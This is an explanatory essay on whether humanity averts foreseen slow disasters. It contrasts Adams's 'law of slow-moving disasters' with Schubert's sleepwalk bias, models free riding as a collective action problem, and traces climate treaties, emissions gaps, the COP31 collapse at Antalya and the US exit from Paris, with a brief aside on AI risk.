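# Climate change and other slow collective failures: does humanity act once the stakes are known?

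## The claim that people act once they see a disaster coming

A slow collective failure is a harm that builds up over years or decades, that experts describe early, and that many countries must act together to limit. Climate change is the best-known case. Others are antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve so that drugs no longer kill them, and the stalled effort to get rid of nuclear weapons. Governments have acknowledged these dangers for decades and set goals for dealing with them, but their actions have fallen short. These cases bear on a wider dispute about whether humanity will avert nearly any disaster it can see coming or let many of them happen. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the dispute because much of their forecasting depends on the answer.

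Optimists have published a strong and a weak version of the claim that people act once they see a disaster coming. Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*, proposed a "law of slow-moving disasters" that allows no exceptions. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome.

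### Adams's law and its examples

In a blog post, Adams wrote that "whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming", it finds a way to avoid it. *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, which appeared by January 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, quotes him from a telephone interview as saying that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He was explaining why the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, would probably turn out all right. He reasoned the same way about global warming in a list that FreedomWorks reposted in *The Future? No Such Thing*. There he attributed the failure of every earlier prophecy of global doom to human resourcefulness, which he said no climate model can predict.

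The blog post offered four examples. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, expected population to outgrow the food supply, but farming improved. People who grew up during the Cold War expected a nuclear war that has not come. People predicted that the world would run out of oil, but drillers found new ways to extract it. They also predicted that the national debt would destroy the US economy, but when Adams wrote, the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was surging.

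Malthus is the best of these examples. World population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, according to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. One of Schubert's readers objected that Malthus had only described what would happen if population grew without limit, and had not thought that it must. Another difficulty is that nobody had to make a sacrifice for humanity to avert a shortage of food or oil. Better seed raises the income of the farmer who sows it, and a high oil price rewards whoever finds more oil. People can avert such shortages by pursuing their own interests, so it hardly matters whether they saw them coming.

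The nuclear example shows only that a disaster has not happened so far. Adams admitted that the world had come close a few times, and the weapons still exist. Another reader pointed out that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it. In the debt example, Adams had substituted the deficit for the debt. The deficit is what a government borrows in a year and the debt is everything it owes, so the debt can grow while the deficit shrinks. A reader noticed that this was happening at the time, and the debt has kept growing since.

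Adams also chose the examples from disasters that did not happen. Nobody would be left to list a disaster that had ended civilization, but smaller disasters that did happen are easy to find. In a comment on the LessWrong review, CronoDAS listed the Mongol conquests, Hitler, deforestation before the industrial age, tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade, with antibiotic resistance as an undecided case. A second commenter questioned what it means to say that nobody fixed Hitler "in time", since the Allies stopped him before the killing in Eastern Europe had gone as far as planned. This commenter argued that without a definition of the disaster, a deadline and some idea of who should have responded, the list amounts to a complaint that bad things happened at all.

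A third participant proposed a minimum condition, that a problem has not been fixed if it is still getting worse. Smoking failed that test, because the number of smokers worldwide was still rising when the commenters wrote, at least six decades after researchers had established that smoking was deadly. The condition seems right, and it is enough to count against the law. But it cannot settle harder cases, in which a danger has stopped growing or is growing more slowly than it otherwise would have, and for those it was fair to ask for a deadline and a measure of success.

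### Schubert's claim about forecasters

Schubert's examples of failed predictions include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and predictions about the year 2000 computer bug. Schubert thought most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it. Forecasters left out that work and assumed that people would sleepwalk into disaster, hence the name "sleepwalk bias".

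Schubert gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is mentally easier than working out how people will interfere with it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, all things considered, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. Because of this confusion, a sound warning can look afterwards like a bad prediction. Schubert suspected that people also have a motive for blurring the distinction. Listeners can shrug off a warning if they know that somebody will act, whereas a flat prediction of disaster alarms them, and their alarm helps to make it false.

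A forecast of disaster can prove wrong because people act on it. Suppose that a disaster has an 80 percent chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point of risk a trusted forecaster announces prompts enough precaution to lower the true risk by 0.6 of a point. If the forecaster announces 80 percent, the true chance falls to 32 percent. If the forecaster announces 20 percent, the true chance is 68 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent is accurate, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the true probability varies continuously with the announced one. The essay recommended conditional forecasts, which give one risk if nobody responds and another if governments respond in a particular way. In the example, a forecaster who announced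 80 percent would look alarmist, even though 80 percent was the correct figure if nobody responded.

After readers had replied, Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it, as in the 2008 financial crisis and possibly with artificial general intelligence.
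- People can observe it, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Schubert's example was climate change.
- Conflicts or free-riding stand in the way and are hard to overcome. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without paying one's share of its cost. The examples were the First World War and, again, climate change.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

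Schubert observed that a catastrophe's speed, poor visibility or low salience can keep people from noticing it in time to act, and that conflict, free riding and technical difficulty can keep them from acting once they have noticed it. Climate change is the only example given for both kinds of obstacle. Schubert also guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between threats and expect people to sleepwalk into all of them to roughly the same degree. If so, the same forecaster could be too pessimistic about how people will respond to a software bug and too optimistic about how they will respond to climate change.

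The readers' replies were mostly counterexamples. One reader listed cases in which everybody assumed that somebody sensible would step in: the diplomats of 1914, who had more than a month; Hitler's generals before the invasion of the Soviet Union; the crew of the *Titanic*, who had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats; and the monetary authorities before 2008. Schubert asked whether these were cases of sleepwalking or of forecasters wrongly expecting action, since only the latter would count against the claim, and repeated that the claim was about the average. Another reader wanted a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, but admitted that it would be hard to collect. This reader also named climate change as a disaster that had happened despite the warnings. Somebody asked whether it had happened, and the reader replied that it was under way, citing coral reefs and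 the slowing circulation of the North Atlantic. The questioner asked again, and the two never agreed on what would count as an answer.

That exchange affects the two claims differently. Adams's law covers every disaster that people can see coming, so a single clear failure refutes it. Schubert's claim compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose forecasters give each of a hundred foreseen disasters a 60 percent chance, and thirty happen. The forecasts were badly biased toward gloom, as Schubert holds, and would still be if climate change were added to the thirty. Schubert recognized that disasters can happen despite the bias, and called it a *pro tanto* reason for optimism, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He also warned that it would be dangerous to relax because of it, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

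The Covid-19 pandemic was the nearest thing to a test of whether forecasters underestimate how strongly people respond to danger. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) compared forecasts from the first weeks with outcomes a few months later. On 1 March one well-regarded forum member, Wei Dai, expected between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown to the degree necessary, but compliance was higher than they expected. European lockdowns brought the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, down to between 0.6 and 0.8. In places without much of a plan, frightened citizens held it near 1 by staying at home. The essay attributed this to a short-term aversion to danger that was stronger than most forecasters had assumed.

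These forecasts were picked out in the essay as mistaken, and part of the error about deaths came from early overestimates of how many patients would need a hospital. Still, neither point easily explains why public compliance was underestimated. The more important limitation, which the essay also stressed, is that the effect depends on an imminent threat and doesn't help where people must plan ahead or look beyond their immediate incentives. People could judge how frightened to be from daily case counts, but voters have no comparable guide to how much this year's emissions will matter in 2080.

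Evidence about slower dangers suggests that people often fail to act even when warned. A report on slow threats by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, concluded that such problems seldom move people to act even when they get attention. It attributed this to evolution, which did not equip human brains to notice large, gradual dangers. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reviewed decades of health and environmental hazards, from lead in petrol to tobacco smoke. In most of its cases, there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action. The agency also examined 88 alleged false alarms and found four in which a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation had later proved unnecessary: a US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. Most of the others were real risks, open questions, alarms that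 had led to no regulation, or choices between one risk and another.

The agency selected its cases for their lessons, so they can't show how often people ignore warnings. The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took warnings about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged them a generation later, when the science had settled. According to the magazine *Resources*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. But Mazur was asking whether the warnings were true. To test Schubert's claim, we would also need to know how forecasters at the time expected people to respond, and nobody in the debate produced such a sample. The bias is plausible, and there is some evidence of it for fast and frightening threats, but its size for slow ones is unknown.

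### The collective action problem

Free riding can stop people from acting even when they all fully understand the danger. Suppose ten countries face a shared threat. Each can pay 5 billion dollars toward reducing it, and each payment brings a benefit of 1 billion to every one of the ten, whether or not it paid. If all ten pay, each receives 10 billion in benefits, a net gain of 5 billion. If nobody pays, nobody gains anything. But each country decides for itself whether to pay, given what the others do.

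| Other countries that pay | Its net gain if it pays (billions) | Its net gain if it does not pay (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

The country is 4 billion better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. The same is true of all ten countries, so none pays, and each forgoes a gain of 5 billion. In general, suppose there are *N* countries, paying costs *c*, and each payment gives every country a benefit *b*. If *k* others pay, a country gets (*k* + 1)*b* − *c* by paying and *kb* by not paying. The difference is *b* − *c*, which doesn't depend on *k*. So when *c* is greater than *b*, not paying is always better for each country. If *c* is also less than *Nb*, all would be better off if all paid than if none did.

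This is a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if everyone contributed but each member gains more by leaving the effort to others. In this pure form it is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because each does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The benefit, such as a stable climate, is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it. Common-pool resources raise a similar problem of overuse, because they are open to many users and each use depletes them. For example, each course of an antibiotic uses up a little of the drug's effectiveness, and the user gets the whole benefit while everybody shares the loss.

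Every country in the example knows all the numbers, so ignorance isn't the problem. Raising the stakes doesn't help by itself either. If each payment brought every country 4 billion instead of 1, full cooperation would leave each country 35 billion ahead, but a country that paid would still spend 5 billion to get back 4, and would still do better by keeping its money. Behaviour changes once a country's own share of the benefit exceeds its own cost, whether because the country is large, the damage at home is severe, or an invention has made the remedy cheap. Adams's law doesn't distinguish between what a disaster would cost everyone and what any one party would save by paying to prevent it.

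A coordination game looks similar but is much easier to solve. Each player wants to do its part if the others do theirs. Suppose the ten countries must each pay 5 billion, and each receives 10 billion only if all of them pay. A country that expects the other nine to pay will pay too, since it gains 5 billion by doing so and nothing by holding back. If it expects even one to hold back, it keeps its money, since paying would lose it 5 billion. Everyone paying and no one paying are both stable, and which one results depends on trust. A credible announcement that the others will pay can therefore be enough to get a country to pay, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it only makes free riding more profitable.

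Real negotiations are more complicated than either game. Countries negotiate repeatedly and can reward or punish one another, which may turn a dilemma into something closer to a coordination game. Countries are also divided internally. Much of the fighting over policy is distributive conflict within them, where groups such as coal owners and solar firms fight over who gains and who loses.

### Stages of response and standards of failure

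"Seeing a disaster coming" can mean several things, and a response can break down at different points. Four stages are worth keeping apart:

1. Experts know about the danger.
2. Governments acknowledge it.
3. Governments set a goal for dealing with it.
4. Action meets the goal.

In many of the European Environment Agency's cases, progress stalled after experts recognized the danger but before officials acknowledged it. The agency judged that the evidence was more than sufficient for earlier action. Businesses whose products did the harm were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive. A defender of Adams could reply that society as a whole had not yet seen those disasters coming. That reply fails once governments have signed a declaration that describes the danger and names a target, as they have on climate change. If action then falls short, the problem arises after people have recognized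 the danger.

We can judge the response to a foreseen disaster against the goal that the actors declared or against what would have happened if nobody had made any effort. By the first standard, action is adequate if it is large and early enough to meet the goal. Suppose that a disease would kill 100,000 people a year if governments did nothing, that they promise to hold deaths to 20,000, and that 60,000 die. The governments have fallen far short of their promise, but they have also saved 40,000 lives a year compared with doing nothing. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, applied both standards to climate policy, listing the treaties, the net-zero commitments and the hundreds of billions of dollars, and concluding that none of it is enough but that it is nevertheless enormous.

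Both standards have problems. Governments may declare a goal for show, or set it so low that meeting it means little. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the effort, so the death toll or temperature in that case has to come from a model. But each standard suits one of the two claims rather well. Adams's law that people avoid or fix every foreseen disaster should be tested against declared goals, since these record what the actors themselves thought avoiding the disaster would take. Schubert's claim concerns effort that forecasters overlook, and the comparison with inaction measures that effort. The same record can therefore refute Adams and give Schubert some support.

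The gap between goals and action reflects the difference between latent control, the ability of people acting together to change course, and exercised control, their use of that ability. The ten countries in the example have the latent control to make themselves 5 billion richer each, but they exercise none of it. As long as people retain latent control, they can still act late, though the delay causes losses.

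Some risks from AI might leave people unable to act by the time they see the danger. Structural AI risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, which can occur without any single accident or malicious user. One form is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces the people they depend on. Optimism about the response to AI has mostly concerned more visible dangers. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticized stories that rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deceptive AI models before 2035 at between 60 and 90 percent. Barnett expected governments to act against the most salient risks, though perhaps clumsily, but named the slow drift of future AIs' values as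 a problem that society might not solve by default.

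## Climate change: what was known, promised and done since 1988

Scientists had described the danger of climate change by the end of the 1970s. Governments acknowledged it in a 1992 treaty, and in 2015 they agreed on two limits for global warming. Warming is about to exceed the stricter limit, and current policies would take it well past the looser one. But the warming forecast for 2100 has fallen by about a degree since 2015.

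### What scientists knew by 1990

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check early computer models' predictions of how carbon dioxide (CO2) would affect the climate. In its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the group estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. It looked for overlooked effects that might make the warming negligible and found none. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, still gave 3°C as its best estimate of the warming from doubled CO2, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4.

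Climate change came to politicians' attention in the summer of 1988. On 23 June James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the recent warming was not natural variation. A few days later, scientists and officials meeting in Toronto proposed that the world cut its CO2 emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third over that period.

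Governments founded the IPCC later that year, and it published its first report in 1990. The panel expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if nobody acted to limit emissions. It was more cautious than Hansen about the cause of the warming so far, which it thought could still be natural, and did not expect to settle that question for at least a decade. But it was confident that holding CO2 at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 percent. The concentration was then about 354 parts per million and is now above 420.

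Climate forecasts were good, though a politician in 1990 could fairly say that the size of the problem was uncertain. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. After they corrected for actual emissions of CO2 and other pollutants, 14 of the 17 matched the warming that followed.

### Treaties from Rio to Copenhagen

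At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and every country eventually joined. The US Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0 (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, 2026). But the convention did not legally bind anyone to cut emissions (Council on Foreign Relations, *UN Climate Talks*). Rich countries accepted a loosely worded aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but by then US emissions were more than a tenth higher. The binding duties were mostly procedural, such as reporting emissions, and there was no penalty for neglecting them. The members also agreed to meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties (COP). They have never agreed on voting rules for these meetings, so they decide by consensus,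 which allows a few determined countries to block a decision.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had much stricter terms. Developed countries had to bring their emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions by 8 percent, while Russia only had to stay level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30 percent added, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But a country could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

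The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol under Bill Clinton but never joined. Senators objected that it exempted China and India, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov et al., 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, nine of them by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990, before the protocol existed. Meanwhile, global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. The targets were too small to prevent this and did not cover the countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

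A second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered even fewer countries. Ratification took so long that the amendment setting these targets entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Governments had meant to agree on a full successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord in the final hours. Several countries refused to adopt it, so the conference only "took note" of it. In the accord, governments recognized the view that warming should stay below 2°C and invited one another to list the cuts they were prepared to make by 2020. Rich countries also promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, but reached that sum two years late. The accord was not binding, but its approach of letting each country write its own pledge became the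 basis of the next treaty.

### Paris and the Dubai text

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it with a stronger one every five years. It must also report on its progress and take measures at home that aim to fulfil the pledge, but it has no legal duty to succeed. The treaty requires the committee that oversees compliance to be "non-punitive".

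US politics partly explains this design. Barack Obama could not expect two thirds of the Senate to approve a new climate treaty. The law professor Michael Gerrard told Carbon Brief that Obama's position was that Paris imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so did not need the Senate's approval. In the last hours of the talks, US lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, and had the word changed to "should".

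Only pressure from other governments, voters and sometimes courts remains, and it has been too weak to enforce even the deadlines for submitting pledges. Only about one country in twenty submitted its pledge for 2035 by the February 2025 deadline, and about a third still had not by October 2026. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments must make their pledges as ambitious as they can and work diligently to fulfil them. National judges may rely on that opinion, but it is not binding.

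Governments held annual climate conferences for almost three decades before they agreed on a text that named fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change, across the whole energy system. At Dubai in 2023, they called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". They also set global targets of tripling renewable energy capacity and doubling the rate at which energy efficiency improves by 2030. They did not divide any of this among countries or attach penalties, and each government could decide what contributing meant.

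### The collapse at Antalya

Three years later, governments could not agree to repeat the sentence about fossil fuels. The 2026 conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, and closed on 22 November, two days late. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), it was the first since 2009 to end without a cover decision, the general statement of what the members have agreed. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, described the failed draft, called the Antalya Pact. In it, negotiators reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal but conceded that the world would soon exceed it. They proposed raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35 percent by 2035 and capturing billions of tonnes of CO2. They left out the transition away from fossil fuels.

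Accounts conflict over who was to blame. European Parliament Research reported that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, along with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and that more than 130 countries then refused a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the European Union for threatening to walk out. They wrote for the Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries' interests. By their count, blocs containing more than 100 developing countries did not support the roadmap for leaving fossil fuels that the EU wanted, and many were ready to adopt the draft despite its weakness on money for poorer countries. One delegate reportedly called the EU hypocritical because it had turned to Africa for gas.

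The two figures cannot describe two opposing camps, because the convention has fewer than 200 members. Some countries may be counted in both, since a country can want fossil fuels mentioned and still dislike a particular roadmap. Neither account comes from a neutral party. One is from an EU institution, and the other relies on unnamed negotiators and counts whole blocs whose members often disagree. But the accounts are consistent on the main point, that under the consensus rule each side could veto the other's text and each preferred no decision.

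The practical loss was smaller than the headlines implied. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including arrangements for the fund that helps poorer countries adapt. The Paris Agreement and the pledges under it still stand, and the pact would not have forced anyone to cut emissions. However, Chatterjee and Kung listed two unresolved items that are the parts of the talks bearing most directly on future emissions: a work programme on raising ambition and guidance on what national pledges should contain.

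### The United States leaves

The United States has left the Paris Agreement but will remain in the 1992 convention for a few more weeks. Donald Trump ordered the exit from Paris in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025). The first exit from Paris had taken effect in November 2020, the day after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Biden rejoined within months. On 27 February 2026 the government gave notice that it was also leaving the convention. Under the one-year rule, a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026), sets the departure for 27 February 2027. In mid-November 2026, 18 members of Congress went to Antalya to argue for a return, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) pointed out that the visit did not change the country's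 status.

No country had ever announced that it would leave the convention. Rejoining the Paris Agreement may be harder this time, because only members of the convention can belong to it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again. Some think its 1992 approval of the convention still holds, but nobody has tested that view in court.

In 2025 the United States had already failed to report its emissions, in breach of the convention, stopped paying its share of the budget and sent no delegation to the talks. It faced no sanction. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the exit was hugely symbolic but would make little practical difference, since the world was already well on its way to a lower-carbon economy. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator, worried that the talks would lose a country that had often brokered deals. The outcome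 in Antalya is consistent with her worry, though governments had reached an overall agreement in Brazil the year before without a US delegation.

The United States has also discouraged other countries from acting. In 2025 it threatened to impose tariffs on countries that backed a plan to cut shipping emissions and to take away their negotiators' visas. The members of the International Maritime Organization then postponed the plan. This went further than free riding, because the United States was trying to stop other countries from paying for a solution themselves.

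### Emissions beside the promises

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have promised with what their temperature goals require. Its October 2026 report estimated global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. That is roughly 50 percent more than in 1990. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Had emissions kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025.

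Total emissions were very slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, but this does not show that emissions have peaked. The difference was far smaller than the margin of error, and CO2 from fossil fuels rose again. Emissions from land use fell enough to offset that rise, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In 2025 the largest increase was in the United States, where demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal.

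UNEP also calculated how far emissions would have to fall to meet two temperature goals and how far they would fall if governments fully carried out their new pledges.

| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to return to 1.5°C with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| New pledges, carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

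The pledges fall short of even the easier goal. Cutting emissions by 45 percent in ten years requires them to fall 5.7 percent every year. Fossil CO2 emissions fell about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, and rebounded the next year.

Policies also lag behind the pledges. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments fully meet their pledges (ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, 2026). If they also reach their long-term net-zero targets, the figure is 2.1°C, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the report. He added that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on course to meet them have typically set targets weaker than current trends would deliver anyway.

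### Overshoot

The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialization. The Paris limits refer to an average over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C, such as 2024, does not breach them. In 2025 UNEP still considered it technically possible to stay below 1.5°C if emissions fell by about 55 percent by 2035. A year later it concluded that governments had lost the chance and the world was certain to pass 1.5°C.

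Overshoot means passing a temperature limit for a time and then coming back below it. It is possible because warming depends mainly on the total CO2 people have ever emitted. While emissions continue, both that total and the warming grow. When emissions reach net zero, meaning people remove as much CO2 as they emit, the temperature roughly stops rising. To lower it, people must remove more CO2 than they emit, which WRI's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) described as moving beyond net zero to net-negative emissions. UNEP calls this sequence "overshoot, peak and decline", a phrase quoted in the Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action* (2026).

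On the best path UNEP thinks is still open, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if governments follow this path, UNEP estimates a two-in-three chance that the peak stays that low and about an even chance that warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Every five more years of emissions at today's level would add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise the peak by about 0.1°C.

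The return depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently. People emit that much in eight years at today's rate. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimated that people were removing about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, accounted for about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the total. Even if the planet cools again, ice sheets that have begun to collapse may keep melting, and species that die out with the coral reefs will not come back.

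The shortfall in pledges looks smaller than it did because the overshoot path allows more warming. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes measured against the new path, but would have been 25 billion against the 1.5°C path UNEP used in 2025. Rogelj warned that this was no sign of progress, because the benchmark had become worse after earlier delays put the old path out of reach. Judging governments by their declared goals therefore makes failure look milder when those goals are loosened in response to it.

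### How much has the effort achieved?

The best evidence of success is the fall in expected warming. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reported that projections based on current policies have dropped by about 1°C since 2015. It also reported that net-zero pledges cover about 70 percent of global emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a separate research project, projected 3.6°C of warming under current policies in 2015 and 2.6°C ten years later. A drop of 1°C is large compared with the total warming since the nineteenth century, which is about 1.4°C.

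Only part of that degree is due to government action. Some forecasters had assumed too much coal use. Hausfather and Peters (2020) pointed out in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that the worst-case scenario in wide use required coal consumption to grow fivefold by 2100, which was never likely. Modellers have also revised their methods. The rest of the fall is mainly due to cheaper clean energy and climate laws, and public policy was also responsible for much of the drop in clean energy prices.

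The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* that between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity fell by 90 percent for new solar farms and 70 percent for onshore wind, while the cost of large batteries fell by 93 percent. The price of solar panels has fallen fairly regularly, by about 20 percent each time the total number ever produced doubles, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 percent of its starting level. For this to happen, somebody had to buy panels while they were still expensive, which for a long time was hardly worthwhile without government support. Japan subsidized rooftop panels from 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed anyone who fed solar power into the grid a high fixed price for twenty years, and electricity customers covered the difference. Chinese authorities then helped manufacturers build factories on an enormous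 scale. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

German customers paid extra for years for solar power, a technology that is now cheap everywhere. In the examples behind Adams's law, by contrast, farmers and oil drillers profited from the remedy all along. The German government wanted to build an export industry as well as benefit the world, but China ended up with most of the industry. The early spending still changed the incentives for everyone who came later, and a country may now build a solar farm simply because it is the cheapest way to generate power.

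The growth of solar power also supports Schubert's view that forecasters underestimate the response to a danger. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had nearly 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024. UNEP wrote that solar and wind power have continually grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement.

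Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They found that each new climate law cut a country's annual CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78 percent during its first three years and by 1.79 percent after that, compared with what they would have been without the law. They estimated that such laws saved 5.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2016. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, used a stricter test. They searched 41 countries for sudden large drops in emissions that coincided with a new policy. Out of about 1,500 policies they found 63 successes, which together saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most of the successes combined several measures, such as a subsidy with a tax.

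The two estimates differ so much partly because the second method misses slow effects. The first may overstate the effect of climate laws, since countries that pass many of them may have been cutting emissions for other reasons, which is hard to correct for fully. Like both estimates, the evidence on carbon pricing suggests that policy reduces emissions. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) reviewed evaluations of 21 pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions, typically by between 5 and 21 percent. Climate policies reduce emissions where governments adopt them, though their total effect so far could be anything from modest to large.

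The action taken still falls short of the Paris goal, which was to keep warming well below 2°C. Current policies lead to 2.8°C, and emissions have not clearly begun to fall, 34 years after governments promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, said in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know*, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions". Adams's law fails at least for the 1.5°C limit, which governments saw themselves approaching and will now exceed. It has not yet failed for 2°C, since the world has not reached it, and the decline in costs makes a faster fall in emissions more plausible than it was in 2015. However, the projection under current policies did not improve between the 2025 and 2026 reports, and the projection under the pledges got worse by 0.1°C, mainly because of the United States.

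### Public support

Lack of public support does not seem to explain the shortfall, at least if people mean what they tell pollsters. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. When asked whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69 percent said yes, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more. People in rich countries were less willing to give than people in poor ones, and in the United States just under half said they would give 1 percent.

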